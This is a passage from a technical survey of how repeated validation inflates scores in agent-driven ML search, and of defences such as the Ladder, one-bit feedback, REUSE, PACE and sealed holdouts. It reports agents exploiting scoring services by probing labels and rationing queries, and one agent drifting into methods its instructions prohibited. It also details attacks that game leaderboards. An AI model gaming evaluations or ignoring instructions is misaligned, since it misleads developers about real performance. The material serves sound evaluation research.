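One fixed step rarely suits a whole competition, because improvements shrink as the entries get better. Blum and Hardt also describe a parameter-free version, which compares the new submission with the current best on each example and calculates the standard deviation s of the differences. It publishes the new score, almost unrounded, if the improvement is larger than one standard error, s/√n. This is a significance test at roughly the 15% level. Blum and Hardt call it a heuristic because it doesn't correct for repeated testing or for submissions that depend on earlier answers.

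They tried this version against the boosting attack on 4,000 labels. The attacker used only the random answer sheets that raised the published score, because the others revealed nothing useful. Each new record made the next less likely, so only a handful of sheets qualified. The error in the final published score was no larger than the winner's curse expected from picking the best of all the random sheets.

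They also replayed 1,785 submissions to Kaggle's photo-quality contest through the Ladder. Among the top ten, two entries swapped places in the private ranking and three changed places in the public one. These changes were too small to matter, since the leading public entry differed significantly from only two of the next nine. The replay shows that the Ladder can rank finished entries about as well as Kaggle did, but the contest had little overfitting. The replay also can't show how well contestants would have done with less feedback, because they had developed their entries using Kaggle's exact scores.

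The self-adjusting step has a drawback for research agents: it shrinks after a small edit, because the candidate then closely resembles the current best. In the earlier keep-or-revert example, each edit reverses 100 of 10,000 coin-flip answers, so one standard error is only 0.1 points. At first, about one useless edit in six would pass. After 1,000 attempts the score would be about 56%, compared with 58% without the Ladder. The earlier example's fixed half-point step avoids this, but it would also hide a real gain of 0.2 points until the agent had combined several such gains.

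### The Shaky Ladder

The boosting attack fails against the Ladder because random sheets soon stop setting records. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt found that an attacker who already knows the answers to some easy questions can get around this. The attacker first answers those questions wrong on purpose, then corrects a few more on each new sheet. Every sheet now sets a record, so the Ladder publishes its score, and the attacker can work out how well the random answers did.

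Each record uses up one step, so the attacker gets about 1/η informative scores. Combining them inflates the result by about √(1/(ηn)). A smaller step reduces the rounding error but gives the attacker more scores, and the two effects balance when η is about n^(−1/3). Hardt proved that no leaderboard can do better than this if it publishes nearly exact scores for new records. For 10,000 examples, n^(−1/3) is 4.6 points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

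Hardt's Shaky Ladder adds random noise to both the comparison and the published score, which lowers the error to the order of n^(−0.4), or 2.5 points in the same example. In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n was enough to remove most of the attack's effect. For the 10,000 coin-flip questions, that is 3 points of noise, which would reduce the combined sheet's score from 60% to 51.7%. Hardt conjectured that an error of order 1/√n is possible. He also showed that any improvement on his bound would improve the best known methods for answering adaptive queries in general, so an improvement is unlikely to be easy to find.

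Both versions assume that all submissions go through one Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), if a participant has M accounts, the leaderboard needs on the order of M/ε³ examples to keep the error below ε. Five agents that share their results are like one participant with five accounts. Giving the team a single Ladder would avoid needing five times as much data.

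### One bit per query

In their one-bit experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave agents even less information than the Ladder does. They set no minimum step, so any rise counted as an improvement, but they limited each search to 50 queries and seven improvements.

Their guarantee also comes from counting. Once the training data and the agent's random choices are fixed, its behaviour depends only on the yes-or-no answers. Each possible history of answers therefore leads to one particular model, which someone could in principle have trained before collecting the validation set. The first submission always counts as an improvement. A history that ends with the seventh improvement is thus determined by which six of the other 49 queries succeeded, and there are about 14 million possibilities. With a 5% chance of failure shared equally among the seven improvements, the error at improvement j is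 at most

√(ln(280·Nⱼ)/(2n)),

where Nⱼ is the number of ways to choose j − 1 queries out of 49. On 5,000 examples, this is 2.4 points at the first improvement, when N₁ = 1, and 4.7 points at the seventh. The number of histories has grown 14 million times, but the bound has only doubled.

A tighter bound is possible for models that are nearly always right, because their scores vary less. For the final CIFAR-10 model, with about 94% validation accuracy, Bertran and colleagues reduced the interval from 4.7 points on either side of the score to 2.5 points below it and 2.0 above. If the intervals for two improvements don't overlap, the later model is really better.

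The guarantee holds only if the developer sets the limits before the search, rather than choosing them afterwards to fit what happened. The agent must also have no other information about the validation examples, such as examples it memorized during training.

In a longer search, Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements in about 700 experiments. With those numbers as limits and right-or-wrong scoring, the same formula would give a bound at the last improvement of 9.6 points on 5,000 examples and 3.0 points on 50,000. The agents in this study searched as well with one bit of feedback as with full scores, so the restriction may do little harm early in a search, when improvements are large.

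### When several submissions can be best

The Ladder reveals little because only a few submissions can set a record in a single ranking. Allouah and Duchi object that many benchmarks have several criteria, such as accuracy on different tasks, and that users weight them differently. Suppose a leaderboard receives three models in turn, with accuracies on two tasks of 90% and 10%, 60% and 60%, and 10% and 90%. The second model is the new best for a user who weights the tasks equally, and the third is the new best for a user who cares only about the second task. A leaderboard that serves both users must therefore reveal something about every submission.

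The number of submissions that can become best in turn, each by a clear margin, can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. The test size needed for k submissions therefore rises from order log k with a fixed number of criteria to order √k with about log k criteria. For a million submissions, the natural logarithm of k is about 14, so a benchmark wouldn't need an unusually large number of criteria to lose the Ladder's advantage, although the theorem does not give the exact constant.

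Even if only the winner's name is published, an attacker can estimate a model's score by repeatedly comparing it with models whose scores they have set deliberately. Restricting the rankings helps more. If users can rank models by any single criterion but not by a mixture, the test size grows with √k only when the number of criteria is of order k.

Allouah and Duchi attacked four language model benchmarks using routers, programs that send each question to one of two existing models with different strengths. The attacker submitted thousands of routers that divided the questions at random, then combined the promising ones by majority vote into a final router. With scalar feedback, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it set a new record. Pareto feedback showed a router's results on each task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least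 one.

The table covers 250 trials per benchmark. The score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the best published score and the best score on held-out questions. One trial in ten had a gap larger than the figure shown. A false winner is a final router that ranked first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
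|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |
| Average | | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95% | 49% |

On HELM Lite, Pareto feedback revealed the results of about 13,000 random routers per trial, while scalar feedback revealed almost none. On the other three benchmarks, scalar feedback revealed about two per trial. With so few revealed routers to combine, the scalar attacker did little more than pick the luckiest of many, so most of its false winners probably reflect the winner's curse. LiveBench was especially vulnerable because its reused part had only 204 questions.

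Neither kind of feedback in the table required a minimum improvement, as the Ladder does. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 8% with scalar feedback but only to 67% with Pareto feedback. A minimum improvement therefore reduces false winners much more when there is a single ranking than when there are many.

These were deliberate attacks, with 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others. But some automated systems use similar feedback for ordinary development. GEPA, the prompt-rewriting program, keeps every candidate that does best on at least one validation example, so each example is in effect a criterion. In a comparison in *RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026), GEPA and a version of AutoResearch typically had the budget to validate only 7 to 13 candidates, far too few for attacks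 like these.

### Choosing what an agent sees

The next table compares several kinds of feedback in the earlier coin-flip example, after 1,000 queries. The test has 10,000 questions and true accuracy is always 50%, so any score above 50% is inflation. In the last column, the agent makes small random edits and keeps those that raise the reported score. With task scores, the agent keeps each edit only on the tasks where that edit helped.

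| Feedback | Boosting attack | Keep-or-revert edits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 60% | 58% |
| Exact score on each of five tasks | 71% | 67% |
| Score rounded to a whole point | 61% | 50% |
| One bit: better than the best so far, or not | 51–52% | 58% |
| Ladder with a half-point step | 51–52% | 50% |
| Parameter-free Ladder | 51–52% | 56% |

Rounding to a whole point stops the agent from accumulating tiny gains, but it doesn't weaken the boosting attack, because the differences it hides, between sheets close to 50%, carried the least information. One-bit feedback defeats the boosting attack but lets tiny gains accumulate, unless the developer also limits the number of improvements. Per-task scores make both problems worse because each task is a smaller holdout that an agent can fit separately. Only the Ladder with a fixed step prevents nearly all of the inflation in both columns, but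 it also hides small real gains.

A cap on queries helps with any kind of feedback. With exact scores and a cap of 100, the boosting attack would reach only 53%. Caps do less against an agent that deliberately exploits the scoring service. Wen and colleagues found that only very strict caps, about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of search, suppressed such exploits. Under any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same exploits. Wen and colleagues report this as a general observation, not a measured comparison of different caps.

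One of these exploits shows why an ordinary query cap doesn't help much. The task was to predict one of two labels for each test example. Agents picked the five examples they were least sure about, changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score rose. This needs only a few queries. One-bit feedback wouldn't prevent it, since "better" or "not better" is enough to reveal the label. In the coin-flip example, 1,000 such queries would raise the score from 50% to 55%. A Ladder step larger than the score change from one example would block the simple version.

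Coarse feedback also makes it harder for an agent to learn why a method failed. Wen and colleagues give the example of a promising idea that scores badly because the training run became unstable. A search that uses only the score may abandon the idea, while an agent that reads the training logs can fix the settings and try again. These logs come from training, so a developer can show them to the agent without revealing anything more about the validation set.

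*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) completely separates the agent's feedback from the results used for selection. After each round, the agent gets a report on four training episodes. Five validation episodes determine when the search stops and which version to keep, but the agent never sees their results. It therefore can't adapt its next program to them, and the main remaining bias is the winner's curse from choosing among the versions. That choice is very noisy with only five episodes.

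Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) take a less strict approach in *VERSE*. They had one AI system improve the prompts, tools and workflow of another that fixes software bugs. The first system could read complete records of the second system's work on 110 training tasks. For 50 validation tasks, it saw the overall accuracy and the identifiers of the tasks that its latest edit had fixed or broken, but not their content. An overall score on 50 tasks carries at most 5.7 bits of information, while a list of which tasks were fixed, broken or unchanged can carry up to 79. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback may make validation accuracy too high, and they report final performance on separate tasks.

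Their experiments also suggest that detailed feedback from training tasks helps. They tested a system that could revise its own tools and instructions between rounds. When the system couldn't test an edit before submitting it, no later version beat the starting one on the validation tasks. With the option to run a draft on a training task first, its final version solved 41.1% of the test tasks, up from 34.0% for the starting version. Each result comes from a single search.

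Validation also uses up evaluations, and Borthwick and colleagues point out that these help to choose between candidates but not to improve the next one. With a fixed budget of 1,500 evaluations, both GEPA and their version of AutoResearch did better with smaller validation sets, which left more evaluations for trying new candidates. Their own system has no validation set. In each round, it compares three candidates on 20 randomly drawn training examples and uses the same runs to produce detailed error reports for the agent.

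This system beat the other two on three of four benchmarks, measured on separate test examples. It also differed from them in other ways, so the lack of a validation set may not be the main reason. The rankings within a round were very noisy. A candidate 1 point more accurate than the other two won only about 45% of rounds, compared with 33% by chance. The approach suits cases where evaluations are expensive and training examples are plentiful, but it still needs an untouched test set to measure the result.

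## Accepting improvements and confirming them on untouched data

When an agent keeps every change that raises its score, some of those changes will be false promotions, meaning that they did not raise population performance. Developers can limit false promotions by treating each acceptance as a statistical test and keeping the current system unless there is strong evidence that the candidate is better. They can also check the result on data kept out of the search.

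### Testing a candidate against the current system

When two systems answer the same questions, only the questions that exactly one of them gets right show which is better. Suppose a candidate and the current system differ on 80 of 2,000 questions, with the candidate right on 48 and the current system right on 32. The candidate's score is 0.8 percentage points higher. If the systems were equally good, each of the 80 questions would be like a coin flip, and the chance of at least 48 heads would be just under 5%, so the candidate barely passes this paired sign test at the usual 5% level.

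The smallest gain the test can detect depends on how often the two systems disagree. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), two methods gave different results on 35 of 200 questions, so the test could have reliably detected only a gain of about 8 points or more. Other pairs disagreed on 2.5% to 7.5% of questions, which lowers the detectable gain to between 3 and 5 points. Similar systems can still be too close to separate, even when they rarely disagree. The five best fine-tuned systems in *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark with 322 test items, disagreed on 3.6% of items on average. At a strict 1% significance level, the smallest detectable difference was 3.6 points, but the largest gap between any two systems was 2.8 points.

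A developer can run fewer evaluations by stopping the test early. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats each test as a series of bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and counts only the questions on which the candidate and the current system differ, multiplying the stake by 1.5 when the candidate wins and halving it when the candidate loses. The tester accepts the candidate once the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the candidate is no better than the current system, the expected stake never rises above 1, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs.

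ZayxShawn tried this on small language models while another model edited their prompts, using 40 questions to judge each edit. When no real improvement was available, the rule of keeping every edit that raised the score accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and the weakest model lost about 5 points of true accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run. An ordinary paired test did about as well as PACE. Each condition had only three runs.

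### From one test to a whole run

PACE's 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. If an agent tests eight candidates in each of 200 rounds and all 1,600 are useless, up to 80 could pass on average. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each useless candidate then has at most a 1 in 32,000 chance of passing, and the chance of one or more false promotions is at most 5%.

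*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar budget for runs of unknown length. Its method, SGM, can give the k-th test a level of 5%/(k(k + 1)), which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.8% for the second and 0.05% for the tenth. These levels never add up to more than 5%.

Neither correction is enough if all the tests use the same data, because later candidates then depend on the examples that test them. If an agent builds a useless candidate on earlier ones that passed partly by luck, the candidate's chance of passing may be much higher than 1 in 32,000.

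Sun and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the agent learns only whether each candidate passed. Their imaginary agent combines a tiny real improvement with a random change that has no true effect. It sizes the improvement so that the combination passes only if the random change happens to help on the evaluation set. Each of these acceptances is correct, but the agent also learns which random changes were lucky. It finally submits all the lucky changes together, with no further real improvement, and the candidate passes. The proof uses graded scores rather than right-or-wrong answers, and an ordinary agent is unlikely to behave this way. But the proof shows that the evidence required to accept a candidate must increase with the number of acceptances, as well as with the number of tests.

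SGM avoids the problem by requiring fresh data for each test once the candidate is final. It also allows the tester to redraw examples at random from a fixed pool, but Wu and colleagues point out that the result then holds only for that pool. An agent that had overfitted the pool could legitimately pass such a test.

### REUSE: a budget for every possible history

REUSE, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, lets an agent reuse one evaluation set for the whole search. The agent sees only which candidate passed, if any, and gets its detailed feedback from separate development data. As with one-bit feedback, each possible history of decisions leads to one particular set of candidates, so every possible comparison could be listed before the evaluation set is collected. REUSE corrects for all of these comparisons, including the many that never take place.

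Before round t, an agent that has had p acceptances, with K candidates per round, could have followed C(t − 1, p)·Kᵖ different histories. Here C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the rounds in which the acceptances occurred. With a total error rate of α, each comparison gets the level

δ = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹].

The first two factors share the budget among rounds and numbers of acceptances. For round 50 after three acceptances, with eight candidates per round and α = 5%, the calculation is:

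1. There are 18,424 ways to choose the three rounds and 8³ = 512 ways to choose the accepted candidates, or about 9.4 million histories.
2. Each history leads to eight new candidates, so there are about 75 million possible comparisons.
3. The other two factors are 50 × 51 = 2,550 and 4 × 5 = 20.
4. Dividing 0.05 by the product gives a level of about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

REUSE uses half of this for the test and half for a lower bound on the size of the gain. If two systems differ on a share d of n examples, the smallest gain it can reliably detect is about √(2d·ln(2/δ)/n). With d = 4% and n = 10,000, that is 1.6 points. The candidate would have to win about 280 of the 400 examples on which the systems differ, compared with about 217 for a single test at the 5% level. With a Bonferroni correction for 1,600 tests, a similar formula gives a smallest detectable gain of about 0.9 points.

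An agent refining a well-tuned model may have no 1.6-point gains left to find. REUSE would then reject nearly everything the agent proposed, including real improvements.

### What the REUSE experiment showed

The experiment used one small task, predicting the type of forest cover from a table of geographical data. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a standard machine learning pipeline. Sun and colleagues ran every acceptance rule with 30 random seeds and checked the accepted changes on 50,000 separate examples. The table shows the results for an evaluation set of 2,000 examples.

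| Acceptance rule | Acceptances per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True improvement | Overstatement on the reused set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, if it scores higher | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points | 0.43 points |
| Paired test at 5%, similar to PACE | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points | 0.31 points |
| Bonferroni correction | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points | 0.21 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points | 0.05 points |

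Almost a fifth of the changes accepted by the best-of-eight rule were false promotions, and every run had at least one. Using a larger evaluation set of 10,000 examples hardly helped. There were still 71 false promotions, because the smaller sampling error also let the agent accept smaller changes. Some changes may be mislabeled, since even 50,000 examples can't reliably show whether a difference of 0.1 points is positive or negative.

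However, the false promotions did little damage, and the overstatement was small. The best-of-eight rule ended with the same true improvement as REUSE, and its worst single acceptance lowered accuracy by 0.89 points. For a developer who only wants a good final model, this experiment gives little reason to replace the simple rule. False promotions matter more if people want to know which changes worked, or if each accepted change makes the system more complicated or expensive.

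The results also don't show that counting histories was necessary, because the Bonferroni correction produced no false promotions either. REUSE did much better than Bonferroni mainly because of how it used its 20,000 development examples. Its agent worked on drafts with those examples and submitted one only when the development results were clearly better. In follow-up runs, it submitted only about four drafts per run. Several small improvements could therefore be tested together as one large one, and the smallest gain that REUSE accepted was 1.2 points.

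Fewer tests also make REUSE less strict. If only one candidate reaches each test, the formula gives the fourth test, after three acceptances, a level of 1 in 8,000. The test itself uses half of that level, which makes it about twice as lenient as the Bonferroni correction for 1,600 tests. When Sun and colleagues instead had REUSE test a candidate in every round, it accepted only one change per run with 2,000 examples.

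One experiment checked whether the test added anything beyond the screening by cutting the development set to 500 examples and letting weaker drafts through. REUSE rejected all nine drafts that brought no real improvement, and all 47 drafts it accepted were real improvements. Without the test, the same procedure made six false promotions in ten runs.

REUSE also calculates a guaranteed minimum for the total improvement, using only the reused set. This minimum averaged 3.1 points with 2,000 examples and 5.3 with 10,000, compared with true improvements of about 7 points.

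### Allowing some mistakes

SGM and REUSE are designed to prevent even one false promotion in a run. TRUST, the method in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026), instead limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad. Its error budget grows as it accepts more changes, and a language model assigns more of the budget to promising candidates.

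They compared it with other rules on three benchmarks and two language models, using 200 validation examples and five runs of 30 rounds for each combination of benchmark and model. Averaged over the six combinations, accepting every change that raised the score improved results by 23.6 points, but 46% of the accepted changes were not improvements. PACE gained 22.4 points, and about 1% of the changes it accepted were not improvements. TRUST gained 24.8 points, and about 3% were not. One version of SGM accepted no changes, and another accepted three in 30 runs.

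SGM's poor result is partly due to the tests used in these two versions. One used Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't account for how rarely the systems disagree. On 200 examples at a 1% level, it would require a lead of more than 20 percentage points. The exact paired test that Wu and colleagues use in their own image-classification experiment requires a much smaller lead when the systems rarely disagree.

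TRUST's guarantee is weak. With the settings in the experiment, it ensures only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted changes will lower true performance by 10 points or more. It also relies on an assumed limit to the bias from reusing examples, and Gao and colleagues have no way to determine the right limit from the data. The theory therefore does not ensure the low error rates found in the experiment.

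### A sealed test, used once

To get an unbiased score for the final system, a developer can set aside a test set before the search and use it only once, after making every choice. A selection set, like the one AIRA2 used to pick its final submission, can't also provide that score, because picking the highest scorer biases its score upward (the winner's curse).

The test should score both the old system and the new one on the same examples, so that the noise depends on d, the share of examples on which they differ. With the constants that *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses for such comparisons, detecting a true gain of g with 80% probability in a one-sided test at the 5% level takes about

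n = (1.645 + 0.842)²·d/g² = 6.18·d/g²

examples.

| True gain | Systems differ on 2% | Systems differ on 4% | Systems differ on 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,200 | 2,500 | 9,900 |
| 0.5 points | 4,900 | 9,900 | 40,000 |
| 0.2 points | 31,000 | 62,000 | 250,000 |

If the developer used separate examples to score two systems that are each about 80% accurate, detecting a 1-point gain would take about 20,000 examples per system, rather than 2,500 shared ones.

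Developers can use a sealed test to evaluate several finalists, provided they are all final before anyone sees a score. For ten finalists, the Bonferroni correction raises the required test size from 2,500 examples to about 4,700. But if a developer sees a disappointing result, resumes the search and tests again, the correction's guarantee no longer holds.

These numbers apply to a particular trained model. When the claim is about a training method, Wu and colleagues count each pair of new training runs, one with the old method and one with the new, as one observation.

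### Refreshed tests

A developer can use new examples for each important decision instead of protecting one test set. ZayxShawn notes that a new holdout in every round would restore the usual statistical guarantees, but that an agent rarely has a steady supply of new labelled data.

A developer with 10,000 examples could split them into four blocks of 2,500 and use one for each of four tests. With a total error rate of 5% and systems that differ on 4% of examples, each test could detect a gain of about 1.2 points. With REUSE, the developer could use all 10,000 examples each time and detect a smaller gain of just under 1 point at the fourth test, if only one candidate reached each test. But with fresh blocks, the developer can give the agent the whole block, with answers, to learn from after each test.

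Newly written questions can also reveal that the old ones have leaked into a model's training data, a problem that no acceptance rule can fix. But the new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, as they were in the ImageNet replication, so the developer should run both systems on them rather than compare scores from different sets of questions.

### A holdout assembled after the search

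The economist Minchul Shin used later data for a final check in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The agent had to combine the forecasts of 23 professional forecasters into a better prediction of economic growth in the euro area. Shin's protocol has four parts: written instructions, a scoring program that the agent may not change, one script that it may edit, and a log of every attempt. After the search ends, the researcher scores the final script once on a holdout.

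Shin ran three searches totaling 661 experiments. The table gives each method's root mean squared error as a fraction of the error from simply averaging the forecasts, so lower is better.

| Method | Search period, 2000–2016 | Holdout, 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Best method from the original study, by search-period error | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Agent, run 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Agent, run 2 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
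| Agent, run 3 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

During the search, all three runs looked better than the published method, and run 3 looked better than run 1. On the holdout, run 3 did worse than the simple average. Run 2 remained the best, but its reduction in error shrank from 49% to 19%.

Adaptive overfitting probably explains part of this decline, since the search score came from only 65 forecast dates. But the holdout also covered different economic conditions, including the pandemic, and the simple average's error doubled. With 36 quarters in the holdout, none of the agent's improvements over the simple average was statistically significant. The holdout can't separate the effect of overfitting from the effect of changed conditions.

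The data were not in the agent's working directory, but Shin warns that the agent may still have remembered them from training. A language model trained on recent text may know how the European economy developed after 2016. The log also shows that as progress slowed, the runs moved towards combining the original method with others, which the instructions prohibited. A good holdout score would not have shown that the agent was no longer answering Shin's question.

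### When evaluations are scarce

An agent that uses more of its evaluations for validation can try fewer candidates. Borthwick and colleagues measured this trade-off in *RoboPhD* by running GEPA and their version of AutoResearch on four benchmarks, with validation sets of 200 and 100 examples. The smaller set gave better results on separate test data in all eight comparisons. If validation size made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 256.

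On the three benchmarks scored as percentages, the gains ranged from 1.0 to 9.1 points. The additional candidates evidently helped more than the additional precision. This benefit should shrink as the budget grows, because a long search brings smaller improvements and more chances to be misled by noise.

A sealed test adds to the cost of the search, and for small gains it can cost more than the search itself. Detecting a 1-point gain between two systems that differ on 4% of questions takes 2,500 questions. Running both systems on every question takes 5,000 evaluations, more than three times the budget of 1,500 for a whole search in *RoboPhD*. An evaluation can cost up to 25 cents on one of that paper's benchmarks, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, so the final test could cost $1,250 and the search $375. Large gains take far fewer questions to confirm. If a new system is 7 points better and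 differs from the old one on a quarter of the questions, about 315 questions are enough.
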